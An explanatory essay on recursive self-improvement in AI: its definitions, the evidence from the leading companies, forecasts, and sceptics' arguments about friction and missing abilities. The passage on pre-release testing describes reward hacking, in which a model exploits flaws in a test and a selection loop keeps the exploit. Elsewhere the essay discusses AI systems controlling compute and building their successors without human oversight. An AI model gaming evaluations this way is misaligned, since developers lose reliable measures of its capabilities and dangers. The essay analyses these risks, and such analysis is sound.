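# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the current evidence, and the limits besides energy

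## What recursive self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each improvement that AI systems make raises their ability to make the next one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from the simplest version, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one again, and so on. The idea is decades old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. Conitzer argues that this has changed because today's leading models can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently over long periods. AI companies have begun to pursue RSI.

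*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a whole laboratory can improve recursively, without one machine rewriting itself. AI agents might write the code while people pick the projects and automated tests score the results. The improvement is recursive if the product of one round adds to the capacity for the next. An increase in the share of research done by AI is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a company could hand twice as much of its research to AI agents and still find each new model as slow to build as the last.

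### From Good's argument to a definition

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought that building it would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both.

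That the machine "could design better machines" follows almost directly from the definition, but an explosion also depends on how fast the gains shrink. If an improvement of 10 units allows one of 5, then one of 2.5, and so on, the total never passes 20. If each improvement instead allows one 1.2 times as large, the total grows without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later also treated Good's explosion as a question about growth rates when a mind uses its cognitive output to improve itself.

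Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, gave self-improvement a rigorous form. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite helps. Its initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, that same code, and a utility function, which assigns a number to outcomes (total future reward, say). It also contains a proof searcher. As Schmidhuber describes the search in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), it generates pairs of a proof and a program until one proof establishes that rewriting the code with its program would raise utility. The condition for a rewrite is

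expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search.

The right-hand side includes every alternative that further search might find, which is why Schmidhuber can claim that an accepted rewrite is the best available overall. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher, so the machine can improve the part that produces its improvements.

The guarantee covers only changes whose benefit can be proved from the axioms, and nobody knows how to prove from axioms that a new training method will yield a better language model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They also observe that working systems use test results instead of proof. Evolutionary agents, for example, vary a piece of code and keep the versions that score best.

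Zhang and colleagues also trace the distinction behind most later definitions. Yudkowsky, writing about what he called "seed AI", used "recursive self-improvement" only for self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance at a task. A chess program that plays against itself gets better at chess, but its learning procedure stays the same. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which includes such cases, ranges from code that merely changes itself (a computer virus that alters its form), through "weak" RSI, which raises performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, to "strong" RSI, which improves the method of improving.

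The difference is easier to see in symbols. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of improvement as

A(t) → U → A(t+1),

where A is the current system, made up of a language model and its harness (the tools, memory, instructions and code around the model). U is the update procedure: it generates a candidate change, collects feedback on it and settles what to keep. In weak RSI, U stays fixed while A gets better. In strong RSI, U is among the things that get better. Zhou and colleagues themselves draw the boundary generously: a system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the change and uses the changed system for further modifications, so that some methods for revising an agent's stored notes count. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is stricter about changes to U. Running the existing procedure once more does not count; a lasting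 change to its objective, its update rule or its selection criterion does.

A rising score is not enough to distinguish these cases. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a test that gives the old improver and the revised one the same starting systems and resources, then checks on independent tests whether the revised one produces larger gains. Few claims of RSI include this comparison.

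### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its development begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's architecture or a cleaner source of data. An AI system can read the literature and propose such ideas. Choosing which ones should get limited computing time is harder to hand over to an AI system, and Der Spiegel (2026) reports the objection that people still choose which part of the code an AI system should improve.

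Researchers then try the idea on small models, because a full training run is too expensive to use on an untested idea. These trials use experiment compute, the computing power that human or AI researchers need to test ideas before a full run. Agents are well suited to this stage because much of the work is writing code, launching runs, reading logs and correcting mistakes. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one such system, A-Evolve-Training, which worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to redirect its later experiments, and modestly improved the model's benchmark performance.

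In pretraining, the full-sized model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text and code. The training compute for this stage, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AI systems can filter the data, write some of it, speed up the code that runs on the chips and watch for faults, but they cannot skip the run, which occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months.

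The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a test suite, a learned reward model or a human judge. AI systems can also write the tasks and serve as judges. In SEAL, a method that Zhou and colleagues review, the model writes material for its own further training, and its performance after that training is the reward that teaches it to write better material.

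Before releasing a model, the company tests how capable and how dangerous it is. AI systems can draft tests, grade answers and read logs that no person would have time to read. Mistakes at this stage affect later models more than mistakes at other stages do, because a model can score well by exploiting flaws in a test (reward hacking), and a loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep the exploit.

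Deployment completes the loop, because the company's own staff use the new model to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this use grew at the company, which makes the Claude models. Staff wrote the code themselves in 2021–2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit entire files.

All these stages use research labour, computing power, data and algorithms. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less computation to reach a given level of capability. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, that expresses this gain as a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 4, a model that used to take 100 units of compute takes 25, or 100 units can produce a model that would have taken 400. The effects of independent improvements multiply, so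 a further factor of 2 would reduce the 25 units to 12.5.

AI systems can supply research labour directly, and that labour can produce better algorithms and some of the data. More computing power, however, also requires someone to make, house and power the chips. Even the added labour does not translate fully into progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results, with only part of the potential gain realised. Human review or a shortage of experimental capacity can reduce the gain further as the volume of AI-generated work grows.

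### Three things under one name

Some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model development, and others only to a fully autonomous process, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published by Fortune. Under the broader definition, RSI began years ago, because developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Much of the disagreement about whether RSI "has started" comes from not distinguishing between a system that improves its outputs, AI that assists human researchers, and AI that builds its successor without them.

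Most published research concerns systems of the first kind. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024–2026 by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process) and by who validates the change. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also alters the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers describe bounded self-refinement, usually with an automatic score and a person auditing the outcome. The survey's sample favours recent work, and a single annotator classified the papers. It also represents open research better than work inside the leading companies, which is visible only as far as they publish it.

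*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) has "recursive self-improvement" in its full title and describes a clear case of the bounded kind. A commercial coding agent wrote control programs for simulated robot tasks and repaired them after seeing test results, but the model that wrote them did not change. In the 14 campaigns with at least one round of repair, success rates rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points. Final scores had almost no relation to starting scores (a correlation of 0.10). Repair brought weak and strong first drafts to about the same limit, which depended mostly on the task.

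The survey distinguishes open-ended RSI by its lack of a fixed outside anchor, but a process can have such an anchor and still be recursive. If AI systems find training methods that produce better AI researchers, and those researchers find better methods, the improvements compound even if people judge every round by the same tests.

AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them lie on a continuum. "The Last AI Built by Humans", a September 2026 preprint by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, divides this continuum into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a Level 1 system carries out improvement procedures designed by human engineers, while a Level 2 system selects how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, the system works out what new information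 or experience it needs and continues adapting after deployment. At Level 5, it continually refines its methods of improvement. At every level, the gains must last beyond a single task and carry over to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed and gives no timetable. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that it describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built. The scale grades autonomy, not speed, so a laboratory where people direct many Level 1 tools could make faster progress than a Level 5 system.

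### Three yardsticks

Arguments about speed rely on three measures. One is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need ten minutes.

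A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

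Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a company's work. If a ten-hour job takes five hours with AI, the uplift on that job is 2. The uplift for a whole company is usually smaller. If coding takes up half of the working time and becomes twice as fast while everything else stays the same, all the work together takes 75% as long, an uplift of 1.33.

Recursion requires that higher capability produce more uplift, and that the uplift bring the next gain in capability sooner than it would otherwise have come. None of the three is a measure of recursion by itself. The two questions at issue are whether evolutionary agents, reasoning models and automated research show a path to such a process, and whether energy is the only thing that could slow or stop it. Electricity limits how much computing power anyone can run. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London,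 calls the idea of AI building ever better AI by itself "nonsense" and names other obstacles: a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

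## The view that self-improvement has begun and computing power is the main limit

Many people inside the leading AI companies disagree with Bentley. They think AI systems already do enough of the research to speed up their own development, and that computing power will largely determine how far and how fast this goes. The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies the implications of powerful AI. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

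1. AI research consists mostly of writing code and running experiments.
2. Models already do much of both.
3. Research judgement, the main ability that models still lack, is improving as other abilities did before it.
4. Each better model does a larger share of the work of building the next one.
5. The process therefore gets stronger for as long as there is computing power to run it.

GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* gives a shorter version of this view, "AI is code, and now AI can code", to explain why the firm co-led a $650 million investment in a start-up of the same name.

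### From writing code to choosing experiments

Favaro and Clark point out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This kind of progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how quickly it gets the results, so computing power matters from the start.

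The fact that most of the work is routine does not show that routine work produces most of the progress. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that human-level AI might need one or two more breakthroughs (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). Supporters can reply that faster experiments would bring those breakthroughs sooner, but this is true only if such ideas come from experiments.

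The evidence that models can do the routine work is strong. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Favaro and Clark warn against treating it as a speed-up of real training runs.

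Another experiment left more of the choices to the model. The problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

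Google DeepMind has started to use AI agents for part of its research. The agents test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results, and they control some of the computing power reserved for Gemini, Google's family of models. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), the company intends to increase that share.

Favaro and Clark concede that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and they regard this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. To test whether the gap is narrowing, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was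 better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so this result does not show that the model has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in four, combining the two rates would mean that the model suggested the better step about 31% of the time. The rise over five months is more informative, although a Claude model did the judging.

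Favaro and Clark think the rise may continue because models have often failed at something for a while and then become good at it, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. They do not identify a training method that would produce good research judgement, and they say it is unclear whether present methods can.

They also argue that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed such judgement. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would direct far more work than before. But the gain would be limited. If choosing directions took 5% of the original working time, automating everything else could make the whole process at most 20 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from improvements in choosing directions.

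### Why computing power would set the pace

AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. The argument requires each model to take over more of the remaining work than the last one did, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expects this. In *Sundar Pichai*, an October 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, he said frontier models "will be better at developing the next set of models". He added that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had just released, was solving problems for its developers that earlier models could not.

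Vihan Jain, who leads work on RSI at Google DeepMind, wrote that RSI speeds up when the team that refines a trained model starts asking for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Such a team would rather have an AI researcher than more machines for its own experiments. Both run on the same chips, though, so a company that can replace its researchers with models still has to divide its computing power between running those models and running experiments.

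Favaro and Clark expect that the pace of research in a laboratory where AI systems do all the work will depend entirely on how much computing power it has, or on how quickly those systems find ways to use it more efficiently. Efficiency could matter more. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told Kantrowitz in 2025 that better algorithms had historically brought greater gains than better hardware in problems such as simulating gravity, and he guessed that the same would be true of AI.

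Pichai says that every company is already short of computing power and wishes it had planned for twice as much, because today's supply reflects decisions made in 2024. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that he also sees some benefit in the shortage, because he thinks constraints push researchers towards more efficient algorithms.

### How firmly its holders believe it

Favaro and Clark write that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable", but that it could arrive before most institutions are ready. They describe three possible futures:

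- **Progress stalls.** Larger models bring smaller gains and judgement turns out to need a new idea, or chip factories, electricity grids and the connections between chips cannot keep up. Favaro and Clark consider this unlikely, because no ability that they can measure has levelled off so far.
- **AI does much of the development, but people set directions and judge results.** A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This is where they think the evidence points.
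- **AI systems build their own successors.** They call this plausible if present trends continue.

They therefore mainly expect a much faster laboratory that people still direct, even though each improvement in its models may speed up the next.

Clark's own forecast is bolder. In May 2026, Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He called this a "reluctant view" because the implications are so large. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he puts the chance at 30% by 2027 and relies mainly on benchmark trends. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his estimates imply about a 43% chance that such a system will appear during 2028 if none has appeared before. His forecast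 is about what a system could do, so a company might have one and still choose to keep people involved.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the intern's research priorities, so its arrival is weak evidence about whether AI will have the judgement to set them within 18 months. Lilian Weng has also left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on RSI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

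Brin said in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and the model working together on the next version. Later that month, Pichai said the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The statements differ more in tone than in substance, since Brin was talking about the beginning of a process and Pichai about its end. Pichai also said that "RSI loops" run alongside human researchers in various parts of model development, and that he expects them to go further in 2027.

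Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of what these loops have achieved. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in the company's models. Yet DeepMind's safety report on Argon, published in October, found no meaningful end-to-end acceleration of AI research and attributed Argon's above-trend performance to more investment and computing power. Kavukcuoglu spoke in late November, after Google had released further models, so he may have meant later gains. For Argon itself, the report's explanation is better supported.

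The shortest forecasts come from researchers whom the firm Gladstone AI interviewed for a report in October 2026. Most of them, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected RSI within three to twelve months. Their forecasts are hard to compare with Clark's unless they and Clark meant the same thing by RSI.

Companies are also spending on the assumption that the argument is right. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's data centres, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that he conceded today's revenue does not justify the spending.

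### Energy as the only lasting limit

A stronger claim is that energy will eventually be the only constraint. On this view, intelligence comes from computation, which comes from chips, and industry can build any number of chips if it can power them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to this position before a US Senate committee in May 2025. *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" and that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. Luccioni, a critic, connects the statement with a Silicon Valley vision of reaching human-level AI through ever larger systems. Two months later, Lichtenberg (2025) reported Altman's view under the headline *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*.

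Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer from a model costs 10 cents in chips and buildings and 1 cent in electricity. If automated factories make the chips and buildings 100 times cheaper, their share falls to 0.1 cents. The chips still need power, so electricity stays at 1 cent and makes up about 91% of the new total.

A simple product shows what "lasting" has to mean here. The useful computation available to AI research is roughly

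E × h × a,

where E is the electricity supply, h is the number of operations that the chips perform per unit of electricity, and a is algorithmic efficiency. While h and a are still rising, AI can improve on a fixed supply of electricity: if each doubles, useful computation quadruples. Energy becomes the only limit once h and a approach whatever maximum physics and mathematics allow, because after that only E can grow. The claim is therefore strongest about the distant future and says little about the next five years, when chips and algorithms may both have a long way to go.

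Altman's testimony also concerned the price and quantity of AI. Cheap electricity could let a company run a million copies of a model, but it would not give them research judgement if the model lacked it. His statement implies that energy is the only limit on self-improvement only if more computation always brings the missing abilities and there is no shortage of chips, money, data or permission. People can hold the main view without accepting either assumption. Favaro and Clark list chip fabrication and the connections between chips as possible constraints alongside electricity, and Pichai attributes the present shortage to how much companies chose to build.

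The main argument and the energy claim together depend on these premises, any of which could turn out to be false while the others hold:

- AI systems improve the methods by which they improve, as well as their products.
- Training can teach models to handle long research tasks, where the reward comes late and good judgement matters most.
- Faster coding and experiments speed up the development of whole models.
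- Each gain in speed produces enough progress to bring about the next, even as new ideas become harder to find.
- More AI researchers can make progress without a proportional increase in experiment compute.
- Chip production and investment can grow as fast as the electricity supply allows.
- AI systems can obtain the data they need, and evaluators can still tell real improvements from false ones.
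- Neither safety failures nor deliberate restraint by companies and governments stops the work.

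## The views that friction or missing abilities will stop it compounding

Some sceptics accept that AI speeds up AI research but deny that each gain makes the next one easier, so they expect fast but not runaway progress. Others deny that language models can do the research that matters most, and expect progress to stall until somebody invents a different kind of system.

### Lossy self-improvement

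Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, makes the case for friction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He grants a good deal. Coding agents have already changed his field, and he expects models to take over small experiments and some choices of network architecture. They might even become good enough to replace most remote workers. But he thinks that progress over the next few years will look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. A runaway, he argues, requires three things:

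1. The loop is closed, so that models keep producing improved models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so that the next model brings bigger improvements than the present one.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert then describes three kinds of friction: AI can automate only narrow research, extra agents bring diminishing returns, and people control the money and the machines. Together, these give a reason to doubt each assumption, though he does not match them one to one.

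The loop is not fully automated while people decide who gets computing power. Lambert doubts that any company will let agents run experiments from end to end, unsupervised, with billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, because today's automated improvements use less than $1 million of resources a day. A company could also remove this friction more easily than any other. Google DeepMind already lets agents control some of Gemini's computing power, and it would have a strong reason to give them more if they chose experiments better than its staff do.

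Lambert's more fundamental doubt is about amplification. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets an agent rewrite the training code of a small language model to reduce its loss, the error in its predictions. But a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model, and a frontier model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model is not to get worse at other things. Models could therefore improve at many tasks without getting much better at building models. He remembers similar hopes for AutoML, a field that tried to find network designs and settings automatically, when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

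The blogger akiranin, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, adds that autoresearch uses the best available model to improve a toy version of itself. Nobody has shown a small model improving another small model in this way, or a frontier model improving another frontier model.

Anthropic's coding data are the best evidence against the claim that AI's gains are narrow. The company had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty. On the open-ended ones, where neither the solution nor the criteria for success were clear, Claude Code's success rate rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The success rate rose less in every easier category. However, these were software problems, and Lambert's claim is about designing whole models.

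Efficiency falls, in his view, because agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and because people have to direct them. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest, the speed-up is

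1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 10% of the work can't be split among agents (s = 10%), ten agents finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it about 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than 10 times as fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives a chess example of the same effect. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. The game supports Lambert's point that greater numbers are a poor substitute for ability. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson, that one better mind can beat a crowd. A self-improvement loop that works would produce better minds as well as more copies. In Amdahl's formula, a new model that cut the sequential share of the work from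 10% to 5% would raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times. The limit on parallel work therefore stays fixed only if new models don't shrink the sequential share.

### Shortages and a steady trend

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, says that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a model needs examples or practice tasks to learn a new kind of work. If either input grows slowly, adding researchers just makes each of them wait longer. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, looked for a data shortage severe enough to stop an intelligence explosion. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow one down without preventing it.

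The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, relies more on measurements. He distinguishes between AI that makes researchers more productive, AI that improves itself with growing autonomy but diminishing returns, and a runaway, which would need accelerating returns. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

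Naam's evidence suggests that automation has risen much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's models now collaborate on or lead more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but the company reports none that they complete autonomously. In the first seven months of 2026, models at OpenAI worked without human help at 80% reliability only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the earlier months. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites another of Naam's graphs, which shows Claude Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on Epoch's capabilities index (ECI).

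Progress that stays on trend can still be very fast. Naam quotes Epoch's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady gain of 15 points a year would be a straight line on the index but would multiply the time horizon by eight every year. Lambert's linear trend and his opponents' exponential one could therefore describe the same progress on different scales, and only a change in the slope would be evidence of compounding.

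OpenAI's 15-minute figure is weaker evidence about that slope than it seems. It measures how long models can work without help, and a laboratory could speed up considerably even with models that often need help. If staff also give better models harder problems, the measured length could stay flat while the models improve. Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew between June and October, but much more slowly than predicted by extrapolations of METR's results or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement.

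The most direct evidence against Naam's view came after his September essay. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *Iron Makes Iron* in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI. If the estimate is right, the rate of improvement has risen at one leading company at least.

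Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* also offers a general reply to the argument from friction. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software probably improved faster, so diminishing returns need not cancel the feedback loop once AI systems do the research.

### Abilities that language models may lack

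Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry is improving the wrong kind of system. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He wants to start again with world models, which learn to predict how actions will change the world, and akiranin notes that he has founded a laboratory to work on the problem. If LeCun is right, automated research could make language models cheaper and better for years without producing the system its supporters expect.

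But a language model could contribute to a successor that is not a language model. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, describes two camps in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). One sees today's systems as pattern-matchers poorly suited to conceptual leaps. The other thinks these systems, even with little imagination, have absorbed enough human ideas to prototype and test designs quite unlike themselves. akiranin adds that the loop requires only skill at AI research, so a system could start it while still far from human level at other tasks.

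Peter Bentley doubts that the experiments so far will lead to anything close to such a system. He told Live Science that software that improves itself is decades old, since evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning both refine a system in response to feedback. Research that leads to a more powerful successor is much harder to automate and depends on human expertise and physical machines, which is why he sets conditions about hardware and real-world testing.

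The hardware condition is too strict, because algorithmic efficiency can rise on a fixed set of chips. Real-world testing is a more serious obstacle. A computer can time a piece of code in seconds, but testing whether a model runs a factory well requires a factory and several months. Supporters can answer that much of AI research can be tested quickly, so several rounds of improvement could happen before slow tests became the limit.

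Another objection is that nobody has said clearly what the "self" in self-improvement is. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) discusses a technical paper's claim that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. Automatic tests supply that signal for coding, but other kinds of improvement need different signals. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot yet generate signals of the same quality for every layer of its own architecture. If so, the part that improves is smaller than the system that produces the improvement, which includes the tests and the people who wrote them.

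He also expects groups of agents to converge on the same ideas, because they are copies with the same training, and compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. His main example is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not choose good hypotheses or start again when an approach had clearly failed. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail in this way.

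Supporters can answer Salvaggio that the "self" is the whole laboratory, including the people who supply some of its judgement and variety.

### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, gave the most general objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, an environment and the tools of a culture as well as a brain, so a designer cannot simply turn it up. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges. Similarly, he thought a superhuman AI placed in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long time, and saw no reason to think that one such AI could then build a better one by itself.

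Part of his case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world poses only the orderly ones. Take a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another head as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2),

so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or about two in three. A rule that always predicts 73% heads does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias and worse on most others. Laplace's rule is more general, and a person, who can also notice that heads and tails alternate, is more general still. Nothing in the theorem puts people at the top of this scale.

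Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but he sees no proof that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This example supports his view less than it seems to, because the rules of Go determine the winner of every game with certainty and AI research has nothing comparable. Chollet's argument still mostly holds where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

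Chollet's essay also makes a version of the friction argument. Science improves itself, he wrote, yet its progress has been roughly linear because bottlenecks and rising complexity absorb the extra effort. Among his critics, Yudkowsky broadly accepts this description of recent science, but he blames human bureaucracies and points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Another critic, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, thinks instead that science itself has been accelerating, because each generation uses the last one's discoveries to make its own. For example, physics gave us computers, which now help with physics.

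Chollet has since changed his assessment of what AI systems can do. The Decoder reports that he describes 2024 as a pivotal year because models began to adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them. A specialised version of OpenAI's o3 then matched human performance on ARC, the benchmark he designed to test this ability. That weakens the claim that AI systems are rigidly specialised, but it does not address his argument about environments and bottlenecks. He defended part of that argument in an undated interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he said that counts of published papers measure the resources that science consumes. He does not appear to have withdrawn the 2017 conclusion.

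### The points in dispute

Four questions separate these sceptics from the people who expect a runaway.

- Do the tools improve themselves? Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing power revising the harness around the model Kimi K3. The number of test tasks solved rose from 69 to 79 out of 89. Schmid classes this as bounded improvement, because nobody showed that the revised system was better at finding its next change.

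- How large is the speed-up? The title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* refers to a claimed factor of 4. The post's own estimate, offered with low confidence, is that Mythos helps as much as making every employee work about 1.55 times as fast.

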